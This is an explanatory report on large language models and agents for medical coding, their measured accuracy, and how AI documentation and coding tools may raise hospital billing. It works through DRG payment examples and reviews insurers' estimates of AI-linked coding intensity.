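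### Language models with and without training

The simplest way to use a language model for coding is to paste the note into a prompt and ask for the codes. Researchers have often cited *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, published by Soroush and colleagues in 2024, as evidence that this does not work. Wang and colleagues argue that such tests underrate language models because nobody had trained the models for the job. They tried two models far smaller than commercial chatbots, and neither scored above 0.06 on the full set of codes when only prompted. Training on notes paired with their correct codes made such models competitive with the classifiers. Reinforcement learning, with the F1 of each answer as the reward, then improved them further.

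Larger models need less help. Yuan and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had two experts code each of 207 outpatient notes and kept 120 for testing. The best model with a one-line prompt, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.43. Detailed instructions and a request to reason step by step raised an earlier version of that model from 0.40 to 0.56. A smaller model, Claude 3 Haiku, scored 0.57 after training on just 67 notes to write each code followed by its description, but zero when trained on the codes alone.

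Hospitals cannot easily share real notes for training, so Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) used invented ones in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*. The team, from the health-software company Veradigm and the data company Snowflake, had a language model write notes around chosen codes, using the structure and style of real records, and then trained the open model Llama 3 on them. On other invented notes, Llama 3's F1 score rose from 0.18 to 0.70 for exact diagnosis codes and from 0.19 to 0.74 for CPT codes.

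Those test notes came from the same process as the training notes, so the model may partly have learned the style of writing that process produces. Cook and colleagues then asked clinical experts to review the diagnosis labels on 100 of the notes. Measured against the labels the experts approved, the model's F1 was 0.44. Recall was high, at 0.86, but precision was 0.32, so about two in three of the model's codes were not among the approved labels. Some of those codes may still have been right, because the experts could reject existing labels but could not add missing ones. For the same reason, the recall figure is probably too high.

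### Looking codes up and checking them

A language model that writes codes from memory can produce codes that do not exist. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on SNOMED CT, a terminology for clinical records. Between 11 and 19 percent of the models' codes were invalid. Some had once been valid, and others belonged to another country's edition. SNOMED codes are long strings of digits, so the rate for ICD-10-CM could well be lower.

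Retrieval can prevent invalid codes. The model picks out a phrase such as "worsening heart failure", a search engine finds the closest entries in the official list, and the model chooses among them. In Born and colleagues' test, this almost eliminated invalid codes, but Opus 4.6's F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.23. The researchers gave the model only five candidates for each phrase and did not tune the search, so a better search engine might avoid much of that loss. They also work for emtelligent and used its competing product to help build the answer key. That biases the F1 scores against the language models, but not the count of invalid codes.

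de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, show how much depends on the search. They gave 33 language models 437 short phrases in Brazilian Portuguese, with search results for each, and asked for a code from a primary-care classification of about 1,300 categories. The best model scored 0.87, but simply taking the first search result scored 0.80. Full notes are much harder, because the software first has to decide which phrases deserve a code at all.

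Yuan and colleagues use a program to check the codes a model first proposes. For each code, the program gathers neighbouring codes from the code hierarchy and the index, then asks a language model which description best fits the note. In one case, the model first chose the code for pain in the right knee when the note described the left, and the check corrected it. Near misses like this are common. When the researchers also accepted codes that matched the right one only at a broader level, up to two levels higher in the hierarchy, the best score from a one-line prompt rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

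The check helped weak systems more than strong ones. It raised Haiku from 0.42 to 0.47 and PLM-ICD from 0.25 to 0.29, but left the well-prompted Sonnet at 0.56. The paper reports an improvement of up to 16 points for Haiku, but nearly all of that came from training the model on the 67 notes, and the check added less than one point. Even a perfect check would have brought the trained Haiku only to 0.67, because a check can't recover a diagnosis when the model's first answer contained nothing close to it.

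### Agents that imitate a coder

*Code Like Humans* divides the work among four agents, following the steps that England's National Health Service teaches its coders. The first agent marks passages that might justify a code, and the second looks them up in the alphabetical index. The third checks the candidate codes against the full list and the guidelines for the relevant chapter, and the fourth removes conflicts and puts the codes in order. Motzfeldt and colleagues tested the system on MIMIC records in which experts had linked each code to the words supporting it. Their best version scored 0.43 when choosing from only about 1,000 codes, compared with 0.48 for PLM-ICD. A medium-sized version scored 0.38 on the short list and 0.32 with all 70,000 codes. Every system tested assigned exactly the right set of codes for 2 percent of records or fewer.

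In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) later ran *Code Like Humans* with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 150 hospital discharge summaries chosen to represent rare codes well. They also built an agent that decides when to search the index, open an entry or consult the guidelines. A separate set of 153 summaries described injuries and complications that need several linked codes.

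| System | Rare codes | Uncommon codes | Common codes | Injury and cause codes (range from rare to common) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.26–0.44 |
| *Code Like Humans* with Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Free agent with Opus 4.6 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.28–0.36 |
| Free agent with GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Opus 4.6 without lookup tools | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.05–0.25 |

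A hospital that buys a coding system based on its average score could find that it performs poorly on some types of code. *Code Like Humans* did best on rare codes but almost completely failed on injuries, because its fixed steps never led it to the linked codes for cause and place. The old classifier still did better on common codes, which make up most of a hospital's work, although it had the advantage of being trained on the same hospital's records.

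The free agent could submit only codes that it had first found in the official reference files. But across the models tested, 74 to 95 percent of the wrong codes were ones that the agent had looked up, checked and submitted. The lookup confirms that a code exists, but the model still has to judge whether the patient has the condition and whether it mattered during this stay.

*LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap. The system, built at Optum AI, uses GPT-5 both to propose codes and to judge them. On MIMIC records, 99.86 percent of the diagnosis codes it assigned existed, but precision was only about 0.40. A single call to GPT-5, with no judge and no debate, had practically the same F1 as the full system, 0.41. For procedure codes, the full system's F1 was only 0.15, partly because one discharge summary often lacks the details that a procedure claim depends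 on.

AI companies have released stronger models since these tests, and newer models have improved so much on older ones that the scores may already be out of date. The information missing from the discharge summaries would still be a problem for any model.

### Choosing the level of a visit

Visit levels need a different method, because the software has to grade the doctor's work. For an office visit coded by complexity, the coder grades the patient's problems, the data the doctor reviewed and the risk of the treatment. The visit qualifies for a level if at least two of the three reach it. Helen's worsening chronic hip condition is a moderate problem, her one X-ray is minimal data, and a decision on major surgery in a patient with heart failure is high risk. Two of the three reach "moderate", so her clinic visit is level 4. If the software wrongly graded her problems as high, two would reach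 "high" and the visit would become level 5.

*Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes ProFees, which Oracle Health built into its medical record system. GPT-4o identifies the type of visit and grades the three elements, using similar past visits as examples. It then reviews its grades against a checklist. ProFees does this three times, takes a majority vote on each element and uses ordinary code to apply the two-out-of-three rule.

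On 99 test visits, ProFees chose the expert's code 4.73 percentage points more often than a single detailed prompt did, a difference of about five visits. The paper gives ProFees's lead over a commercial rule-based product as 36.85 points in one place and 30.61 in another. The results table supports the larger number, because ProFees scored 33.73 points above the simplest prompt and the commercial product scored 3.12 below it. The smaller number comes from subtracting the 3.12 instead of adding it.

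Nassar and colleagues do not publish either system's accuracy. ProFees scored about 37 percentage points higher than the commercial product, so the commercial product was right on at most about 63 percent of the visits, while ProFees could have been right on anywhere from about 37 to 100 percent. The same in-house expert coded both the test visits and the visits used to develop ProFees. ProFees may therefore have learned that expert's preferences, and another expert might have graded it lower.

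### What kinds of mistakes remain

Ghaffari and colleagues had a language model sort 1,028 differences between their system's codes and the hospital's by type. About 22 percent were codes that the record did not justify, 21 percent were documented conditions that the system missed, and 13 percent had the wrong degree of detail. No professional coder checked the sorting, so these percentages are rough.

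The phrase "history of" causes coding errors because it can refer to either a past condition or a current one. "History of stroke" usually means the stroke is over, and coding it as a new one would make the patient look acutely ill. But doctors also write "history of heart failure" about patients who still have it. *Code Like Humans* often missed such cues, including "Hx of CVA" (a past stroke), "quit smoking" and drug names such as warfarin.

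Software can also miss a negation, as in the example of Helen's pneumonia, but none of these studies counts such errors separately. A plain "no pneumonia" is easier to interpret than a record in which an emergency doctor writes "pneumonia" on Monday and a radiologist rules it out on Tuesday, because the software then has to work out which entry to follow.

Suspected conditions are hard to code because the rule depends on where the patient was treated. After an inpatient stay, US coders record a diagnosis that is still "probable" or "suspected" at discharge as if it were confirmed. For an outpatient visit, they must leave it out. Yock and colleagues describe an AI agent that looked up the rule and correctly coded both conditions for an inpatient whose discharge diagnosis was colitis or acute appendicitis. Yuan and colleagues found that models often coded suspected conditions in outpatient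 notes, so a patient who had a test to rule out cancer could end up with cancer on a claim.

The models in that study generally assigned too many codes. They added codes for symptoms that another diagnosis already explained, such as difficulty walking in a patient with a displaced spinal disc. One model mistook an ordinary haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, a diabetes test, and coded the patient as having diabetes. A human coder who checks the list can remove extra codes more easily than find missing ones. In autonomous coding, nobody removes the extra codes, and some of them raise the payment.

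Mistakes that start with an ambient scribe are the hardest to catch at this stage. Suppose Helen tells the surgeon that she has stopped taking a blood thinner, but the scribe writes that she takes one. The coding software then assigns the code for long-term use of blood thinners. A reviewer comparing the code with the note would see that they match, and an accuracy test based on the note would count the code as correct. To find the mistake, someone would have to check the original conversation, but GAO warns that some scribe products do not keep the recording or the transcript. None of the coding studies here measures how often such errors go undetected.

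### How well human coders do

An F1 of 0.6 is less alarming given that human coders also make mistakes. Cook and colleagues cite studies in which the accuracy of manual coding ranged from about 50 to nearly 100 percent, with a median near 80 percent in some settings. Nassar and colleagues compared the visit levels their hospitals had billed, each set or confirmed by a professional coder, with those chosen by their own expert. The two matched for 52 of 117 visits, or 44 percent. Nassar and colleagues also cite federal auditors who found that 42 percent of Medicare claims for such visits in 2010 were miscoded, some too high and some too low.

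Disagreement among coders also makes the software's scores harder to interpret, because coders produced the answer key. MIMIC's key consists of the codes the hospital recorded, and the hospital's coders could see the whole chart. Ghaffari and colleagues put 25 percent of the differences in a category made up mostly of codes with no apparent support in the discharge summary that the software read. Software that read the summary perfectly would still have been marked wrong on those codes.

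Poor answer keys can't explain all the errors, though. The records used to test *Code Like Humans* had keys tied to specific words in the text, and the experts agreed almost completely after discussing their differences, but the scores were still low.

To compare human coders and software fairly, researchers would have to give both the same records and have independent experts decide the correct codes. Cook and colleagues cite work on emergency department notes in which language models with lookup tools matched or beat human coders. That result may not apply to long inpatient stays, which usually produce longer and less predictable lists of codes than emergency visits.

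### Vendors' claims

In a July 2026 report, GAO found few independent studies of AI coding tools. It repeats one developer's claim that its software generated codes with more than 95 percent accuracy at a five-hospital health system and cut annual coding costs in the system's emergency departments by more than $1 million. GAO does not specify what information hospitals and policymakers would need to judge such tools.

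The developer's 95 percent figure and the much lower research scores could both be accurate. A commercial product can learn from a hospital's own records and specialise in one type of visit, while researchers have mostly tested general-purpose models on complicated hospital stays. The company may also have counted either single codes or whole claims. If it counted single codes, and errors are independent, a claim with ten codes would be entirely correct only about 60 percent of the time. A 95 percent score on whole claims would be far better than any result in the published research.

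The company may also have left out the cases that its software passed to human coders. If a program codes 700 of 1,000 visits by itself and gets 665 right, its accuracy on those visits is 95 percent. But the other 300 visits are probably the difficult ones, and the hospital still has to pay people to code them. Or the company may have counted a code as correct whenever a reviewer left it unchanged, in which case the figure would partly measure how carefully the reviewers checked. GAO does not say how the company calculated the figure.

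## How AI documentation tools can raise billed severity

An AI tool can raise the amount a hospital bills even if every code it adds is correct, because doctors often treat more problems than they write down. Whether the hospital is owed the extra money or is being overpaid depends on how many of its old claims were too low, how many were too high, and whether the tool looks for both kinds of error.

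### A fuller note supports a higher visit level

Helen Marsh's clinic visit was level 4 because her problem was moderate, the risk was high and the data were minimal. If the surgeon had also examined the X-ray images personally and phoned Helen's cardiologist about the risks of surgery, those two steps together would have counted as extensive data under the US rules. Two of the three elements would then have reached the top grade, making the visit level 5. A surgeon who types the note at the end of a long day may leave both steps out. If the surgeon mentions them to Helen, an ambient scribe can put them in the note.

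Clinicians can also choose the level by time. For an established patient, 30 minutes of the clinician's time on the day of the visit supports level 4, and 40 minutes supports level 5. Allison Oakes of the data company Trilliant Health points out in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* that scribes record the length of a visit very reliably. A doctor who used to guess 35 minutes may now be able to show 41. But time spent writing the note counts too, so a scribe that shortens the writing can lower the total.

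When an insurer pays for each service separately, the extra money from higher billed severity goes to the clinician's practice or health system. In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Oakes gives the example of a $100 visit that the practice now bills at $130, although the treatment and conversation are the same. A patient who pays 20 percent of the price owes $26 instead of $20, and one who has not yet met the deductible owes the full extra $30.

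### A secondary diagnosis lifts the DRG

For inpatient stays, the main tool is documentation-review software, which scans the chart for gaps. It can propose missing diagnoses and more severe versions of existing ones, according to *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. A coder still can't use a suggested diagnosis unless a doctor has confirmed it.

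Medicare's basic payment for the stay follows a short formula:

**Payment = base rate × DRG weight**

The weight reflects how much a typical stay in that DRG costs compared with other stays. According to CMS's *Acute Inpatient PPS*, the agency first adjusts the base rate for local wages. Hospitals that treat many low-income patients also get a percentage on top of the result.

Suppose a man spends a few days in hospital with pneumonia. The rules in CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v43.0 Definitions Manual* put his stay in one of three DRGs. If the claim lists no complicating diagnosis, the stay goes in the lowest-paid DRG. Listing chronic diastolic heart failure would move it to the middle one, and listing an acute worsening of that heart failure would move it to the highest-paid one.

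The amounts below use the fiscal year 2026 national base rate of $6,752.61, given in *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the Illinois hospital association (IHA). The weights and average stays are CMS's figures for the same year, reprinted in Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* price list.

| Claim for the pneumonia stay | DRG | Weight | Payment | Average stay in this DRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
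| No complicating diagnosis | 195 | 0.6285 | $4,244 | 2.7 days |
| One complicating diagnosis (CC) | 194 | 0.8059 | $5,442 | 3.4 days |
| One major complicating diagnosis (MCC) | 193 | 1.3144 | $8,876 | 4.9 days |

The ordinary complicating diagnosis adds $1,198 to the payment, and the major one more than doubles it by adding $4,632. Where wages are 20 percent above the national average, the major diagnosis adds about $5,243, because CMS applies the wage adjustment to 66 percent of the base rate. Medicare also makes a smaller payment for buildings and equipment, and that payment rises with the same weight.

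CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* keeps the same three-way split for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. IHA gives the new base rate as $6,848.98, about 1.4 percent higher, though CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026) lists a later correction notice. CMS also updates the weights every year, so today's payments differ somewhat from those in the table.

The first major diagnosis on a claim changes the DRG and brings the hospital more money. A second adds nothing to the payment but protects it if the insurer strikes out the first. A tool built to raise revenue would therefore concentrate on claims with no major diagnosis yet.

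### More recorded diagnoses raise the risk score

Helen's Medicare Advantage plan gains from her diagnoses in a different way, through a risk score based on diagnoses recorded during the previous year. Suppose the government pays the plan $1,000 a month for a member with a score of 1.0, and heart failure adds 0.3. If a doctor records Helen's heart failure at a visit this year, the plan receives an extra $300 a month next year, or $3,600 in all. The plan doesn't get this money if nobody records the diagnosis, even though Helen is just as ill.

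Long-lasting conditions therefore have to appear in the record again every year. Dai and colleagues note that hospitals already used pop-up reminders in their record systems for this before AI scribes arrived. A scribe can do the same less visibly, by including an old condition in the draft whenever the patient mentions it.

Taxpayers fund the extra payment, which goes to the plan. A clinic whose contract passes on 80 percent of the plan's revenue would get $2,880 of the $3,600, while one that charges the plan per visit would get none. Dai and colleagues see similar incentives in payments for primary care in the English NHS, though they think the sums may be smaller there.

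### Where the incentive enters the software

Developers decide which errors a tool checks for. Software that can find a missing diagnosis could also find a coded diagnosis that the record does not support. But if the hospital bought it to recover missed revenue, the developer may build only the alerts for missing diagnoses. The software would then flag possible kidney injury in patients who lack the code, but would not flag the code in patients whose kidney tests were normal.

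The threshold for showing a suggestion also affects billing. A developer interested in accuracy might show a diagnosis only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. One interested in revenue would set the threshold much lower. Suppose a major complicating diagnosis adds $4,632, and a rejection by the insurer costs the hospital $100 in staff time. Billing the diagnosis then pays off if the insurer accepts it more than about 2 percent of the time (100 ÷ 4,732). Fraud penalties and careful doctors keep hospitals well away from that extreme, but a developer can still lower the threshold a little without anyone outside the company noticing. Oakes says the scribes' effect on billing likewise depends on "how they're tuned".

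Developers can also introduce a bias by tuning the software on accepted claims. The software then learns which diagnoses insurers pay for, and these may differ from the diagnoses patients have. Insurers pay many claims without reading the medical record, so a false diagnosis on a paid claim would count as a correct example. The software would also learn to avoid true diagnoses that a particular insurer often contests.

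Accepting AI-suggested diagnoses by default makes doctors a weaker check on them. A diagnosis that the software puts in the draft note stays there unless the doctor removes it. Signing the note takes a second, while rejecting a doubtful diagnosis may mean opening the chart and looking through several days of results. For this reason, Dai and colleagues want health systems to turn off automatic acceptance and make clinicians actively review diagnoses and billing details.

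A vendor's pricing can add to the pressure to bill for higher severity. If a vendor takes 20 percent of added revenue, it earns $926 when its software adds a major complicating diagnosis to the pneumonia claim, and nothing when it removes one. There appear to be no public figures on how many AI contracts work this way. A flat fee weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, since a hospital deciding whether to renew will probably compare the fee with the added revenue.

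Vendors do advertise by return on investment. Wennberg and colleagues collected examples:

- SmarterDx, which sells chart-scanning software, promises five dollars back for every dollar spent, starting on the first day. It also says it found $11.3 million a year at McLaren Health Care.
- Ambience, which sells a scribe, claims an extra $13,000 per clinician per year.
- Arintra, which sells autonomous coding, reports a 5.1 percent rise in revenue at Mercyhealth.

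These figures come from advertising, and an insurers' association chose them to support its argument, so they are weak evidence of what hospitals earn. They are better evidence of what vendors think hospitals want to buy. They all measure added revenue, not how many of the added diagnoses were correct. The promised five-to-one return would also require changing many claims. A hospital that spent $1 million would need $5 million back, which is the added payment from moving about 1,080 pneumonia stays from no complicating diagnosis to a major one.

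Dai and colleagues explain why scribe vendors have moved toward coding. The company Doximity now gives US physicians a basic scribe for free, so its competitors have to sell something beyond transcription. Insurers don't pay hospitals separately for using a scribe, so hospitals look to cover the subscription cost through better coding.

A hospital that doesn't adopt AI documentation tools may also lose money. If insurers respond to higher-severity codes by cutting their rates for everyone, the hospital gets the lower rates without ever having had the extra revenue. Dai and colleagues expect this to hurt small practices and clinics that serve poorer patients most, because large health systems have the staff and capital to adopt the tools first.

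### How correcting only undercoding raises the average bill

Suppose a hospital bills Medicare for 1,000 pneumonia stays. On 100 claims the coders miss a complicating diagnosis, and on another 100 they bill one that the patient did not have. Each mistake changes the payment by $1,198, so the underpayments and overpayments cancel out. The hospital receives the right total even though 200 of its claims are wrong.

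| What the tool does | Claims too low | Claims too high | Total compared with the correct amount | Average per stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | $0 | $0 |
| Adds 80 true missed diagnoses | 20 | 100 | +$95,840 | +$96 |
| Adds 80 true and 20 false diagnoses | 20 | 120 | +$119,800 | +$120 |
| Adds 80 true diagnoses and removes 80 false ones | 20 | 20 | $0 | $0 |

If the tool adds 80 true diagnoses, the hospital can defend every one, and an auditor who checked only the tool's suggestions would find nothing wrong. But Medicare now overpays by $95,840 in total, because the old overbilling remains and most of the underbilling that offset it is gone.

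If doctors also accept 20 false suggestions, Medicare pays another $23,960 for illnesses the patients did not have. Yet 80 percent of the diagnoses the tool added would still be correct, which a vendor could reasonably advertise as good accuracy.

A tool that corrects both kinds of error improves accuracy far more, cutting wrong claims from 200 to 40. But it earns the hospital nothing extra, so a finance office that judges software by added revenue would have no reason to buy it.

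The result changes if the hospital starts out mostly undercoding. Suppose 180 claims were too low and 20 too high, leaving the hospital $191,680 short. A tool that found 80 percent of the missed diagnoses and made no mistakes would recover $172,512. The average bill would rise by about $173, more than in any row of the table, and the hospital would still receive less than it had earned.

### The case for fuller coding

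Defenders of these tools think most hospitals start out undercoding. Oakes gives three possible reasons: incomplete notes, poor coding habits and fear of the False Claims Act, the federal law that penalises false bills to the government. A doctor who worries about an audit can bill a level 4 visit as level 3, and the insurer is unlikely to object.

Trilliant found that visit levels rose at all six health systems it studied after they announced AI scribes. Because the six differ in size and location, Oakes suspects that their doctors had been undercoding. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the scribes were all biased towards higher codes, and Oakes acknowledges that there is no hard evidence either way. Each side's interpretation also favours its clients, since Trilliant's main customers are hospitals and Wennberg and colleagues work on behalf of insurers.

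Clinicians who use scribes also deny that they are trying to bill more. Luann Racher, an obstetrician at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, told TechTarget that the aim is accurate and precise documentation, and that doctors there check each note before it goes to the billing team. A hospital's finance staff may still value AI for other reasons. In a case study of the same institution, SmarterDx credits its chart-scanning software with $5.3 million in new revenue a year. That revenue may be fully justified, but the doctors' good intentions in using a scribe don't show whether it is.

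Complete records can also direct money to sicker patients. Pneumonia patients with a major complicating diagnosis stay an average of 4.9 days, compared with 2.7 days for those with none. If nobody records that a patient's heart failure got worse, the hospital receives $4,244, even though that patient may need as much care as those for whom it receives $8,876. Hospitals with very sick patients and few staff to check the records could lose the most. In Medicare Advantage, a plan that receives too little for its sickest members has a reason to avoid enrolling them. Dai and colleagues add that a complete record might prompt earlier treatment, which could improve patients' health and perhaps lower later costs.

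Hospitals also have a duty to code accurately. Federal rules require them to follow the official US coding guidelines, which call for coding all conditions that affected a patient's care, whether or not they raise the payment. Leaving out a real illness to be safe is therefore also a coding error. But the same duty requires hospitals to leave out diagnoses the patient does not have, so it can't justify a tool that looks only for missing diagnoses.

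Even accurate corrections can lead to overpayment for a while, because CMS calculates DRG weights from past claims. If hospitals used to leave out complicating diagnoses, some costly patients were coded to the lowest-paid pneumonia DRG and pushed up its weight. Hospitals as a group were therefore already getting part of the money for those patients. When software moves such patients to a higher-paid DRG, the lowest-paid one keeps its inflated weight until CMS has newer claims. According to IHA, the weights for fiscal year 2027 come from stays between October 2024 and September 2025. However, a hospital that undercoded much more than others was underpaid and has a stronger case for the extra money.

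### When a diagnosis rests on one laboratory value

Suppose the pneumonia patient's blood sodium is 134 one morning, and the laboratory's normal range starts at 135. The next day it is 136, without treatment. The low reading is real, but it is debatable whether it amounts to an illness. Low blood sodium counts as a complicating diagnosis, so adding it could bring the hospital $1,198.

The coding guidelines do not settle whether a sodium result of 134 should be coded. Under the guidelines, coders leave out an abnormal result unless the doctor considers it clinically significant. A secondary diagnosis must also have led to some evaluation, treatment, testing, extra nursing or a longer stay. But hospitals often repeat blood tests daily anyway, and someone could count the second sodium test as evaluation. The code also depends on the doctor's statement that the patient has the condition, not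 on a fixed medical definition. If software flags the 134 and the doctor agrees that it was low sodium, the coder can report it. An insurer that carries out clinical validation may still refuse to pay for it.

Software makes such cases much more common because it can check every result for every patient, which human reviewers don't have time to do. Laboratories usually set a test's normal range to cover about 95 percent of healthy people. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one result falls outside its range is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Hospital patients often have far more than 20 results, so a tool that looks for single abnormal values will nearly always find one.

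These diagnoses can be hard to judge from insurance claims alone, as anaemia after childbirth shows. Mothers normally lose some blood during delivery, and heavy bleeding can lower haemoglobin enough to cause weakness, dizziness or shortness of breath. Wennberg and colleagues treat a blood transfusion as a sign that the anaemia was serious, because transfusions are easy to identify in claims. But doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron or just monitor it, so the lack of a transfusion does not prove that the diagnosis was false.

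A reviewer would need to see the woman's earlier haemoglobin results, how much blood she lost, her symptoms and what her doctors did about them. Even then, two careful doctors could disagree. If the software raises the question only for women who do not yet have the code, these borderline cases can increase a hospital's bills but never reduce them.

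## Whether hospital bills have risen because of AI

US hospitals have coded more of their patients as seriously ill since generative AI arrived, and insurers have paid more as a result. It is much harder to show how much of the increase AI caused. The largest estimates come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of insurers that pay these bills.

### Hospitals where coded severity grew fastest

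BCBSA published its first estimate in March 2026, based on the analysis by Wennberg and colleagues. They used claims for commercially insured patients who stayed in hospital between April 2022 and March 2025. They looked only at DRGs with more than one severity level, and called an admission complex if its DRG reflected a complicating diagnosis. They compared the tenth of hospitals where the share of complex admissions had grown most with all the others.

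| Quarter | Complex admissions, fastest-growing tenth | Complex admissions, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| October–December 2023 | 54.2% | 53.5% |
| April–June 2024 | 55.1% | 52.5% |
| January–March 2025 | 59.8% | 55.4% |

Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as a baseline from before hospitals used much AI. But the fastest-growing group of hospitals had already gained 7.4 of its 13 percentage points by the end of 2023. Either something else drove more than half of the rise, or these hospitals adopted AI earlier than the researchers assumed. The data can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers did not know which hospitals used AI. They inferred its role from the timing, national surveys and vendors' press releases.

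Picking hospitals by their growth also guarantees a large difference between the top tenth and the rest. This would happen in any three-year period, including one before AI existed, because some hospitals always grow faster than others. They may have hired a new documentation team, merged with another hospital, or grown faster by chance.

The fastest-growing group's complex share started 4.4 points below that of the other hospitals, which suggests that some hospitals in the group had been undercoding. But it finished 4.4 points above theirs. If the group had just caught up with the others, its share would have risen by 8.6 points instead of 13.

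The season also affects the comparison, which runs from a spring quarter to a winter one. At the other hospitals, the complex share fell in the spring of 2023 and again in the spring of 2024. It rose 4.2 points over the full comparison, but only 1.3 points between the spring quarters of 2022 and 2024. In the fastest-growing group, the share rose 8.3 points between those two spring quarters, so the season cannot explain that group's rise.

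To estimate the cost, Wennberg and colleagues compared what insurers paid in 2024 and early 2025 with what they would have paid if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its baseline level. This method removes the effect of rising prices, but it counts every additional complex admission as a result of coding, even if the patient was sicker. The researchers found inpatient costs per member rose by about 9 percent from 2023 to 2024, and they attribute about a fifth of that, or 1.8 percentage points, to coding intensity.

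The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, gives national totals of $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care, and says this spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding. The published analysis covers only inpatient claims, so it doesn't explain how BCBSA arrived at the outpatient figure, which makes up most of the combined total. HFMA (2026), the association for health-care finance staff, reports that an expert on the hospitals' side attributes the increase to more accurate documentation.

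### Anaemia after childbirth

Wennberg and colleagues also tested whether treatment had increased along with coded severity. They looked at anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, which counts as a complicating diagnosis, and used blood transfusions as the sign of treatment. This time they divided hospitals by whether the share of mothers coded with anaemia had grown by about 30 percent or more.

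| Hospitals | Coded anaemia, spring 2022 | Coded anaemia, early 2025 | Transfusions, spring 2022 | Transfusions, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High growth in coded anaemia | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Coded anaemia tripled at the high-growth hospitals, while the transfusion rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, an increase of about half from a low starting point. Wennberg and colleagues describe the transfusion rate as relatively flat. A large increase in severe bleeding would probably have led to a larger rise in transfusions, so most of the change must have been in how hospitals coded their patients.

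The transfusion figures can't show whether the new codes were correct. If the same proportion of mothers had always been anaemic but hospitals had often failed to code it, better coding would also have raised the recorded anaemia rate without raising the transfusion rate. The missed cases would mostly have been mild ones that needed no transfusion, because a doctor who orders a transfusion is likely to write down the reason.

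The high-growth hospitals may have undercoded at first and later overcoded. In 2022 they coded anaemia in about five mothers for every one who received a transfusion, compared with about seven at the other hospitals. By 2025 they coded it in about ten, while the other hospitals still coded it in about seven. If the other hospitals' rate was right, catching up with them would explain about half of the increase, but nobody has checked whether it was.

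One Blue Cross insurer did check some medical charts, auditing maternity cases at a hospital system that was among the largest national outliers. The share of the system's maternity admissions coded with anaemia rose from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. Fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. If those cases were typical, fewer than 4.7 percent of the system's maternity patients had a valid anaemia diagnosis in 2024, and about 19 percent were wrongly coded as anaemic.

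This audit is the best evidence in the analysis that hospitals billed for illnesses patients did not have. But the insurer had a financial interest in the result, and the published account does not report the number of cases, how the insurer chose them, what criteria it used or whether the hospital system used AI. The auditors looked only at mothers who had the code, so they could not find out how many anaemic mothers lacked it.

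The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association has published conflicting figures for the cost of these codes. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that coded anaemia added $22 million to maternity spending over the three-year study. The association's web summary, *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, gives the same figure for one year.

### The estimate of $942 million

BCBSA released a second analysis of inpatient bills in September 2026. According to the Reuters report *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026), more intense coding cost Blue Cross insurers an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this. The insurers cover more than 100 million people, so the extra cost was less than $5 per member per year.

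The March and September inpatient estimates use different baselines and overlap in time. Adding them would count some spending twice, and the larger September figure does not show that the problem grew.

Among patients in the new analysis who had major bowel surgery, coded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55 percent and coded excess acid in the body by 33 percent between early 2023 and late 2025. These are relative increases, so a 55 percent rise could mean a change from 2 to 3.1 percent of patients or from 20 to 31 percent. BCBSA also found that coded anaemia rose in these patients but transfusions did not, which leaves the same uncertainty as in the maternity data.

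BCBSA's staff are more cautious than the headlines. Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's vice president of clinical affairs, asked why two similar hospitals treating similar patients would diverge. Hashmi thought that some of the new coding might be correct but that "technology-enabled upcoding" was the more likely explanation. Hospitals could also diverge if one hired more coders or brought in a consultant.

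Bot Mutiny's news summary *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes Luke Chalker, who leads data science at the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), as telling CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity". BCBSA noted that more than 60 percent of hospital systems began using AI coding tools while complex coding was growing. But it named no hospitals or vendors, and it did not show that any particular diagnosis was wrong.

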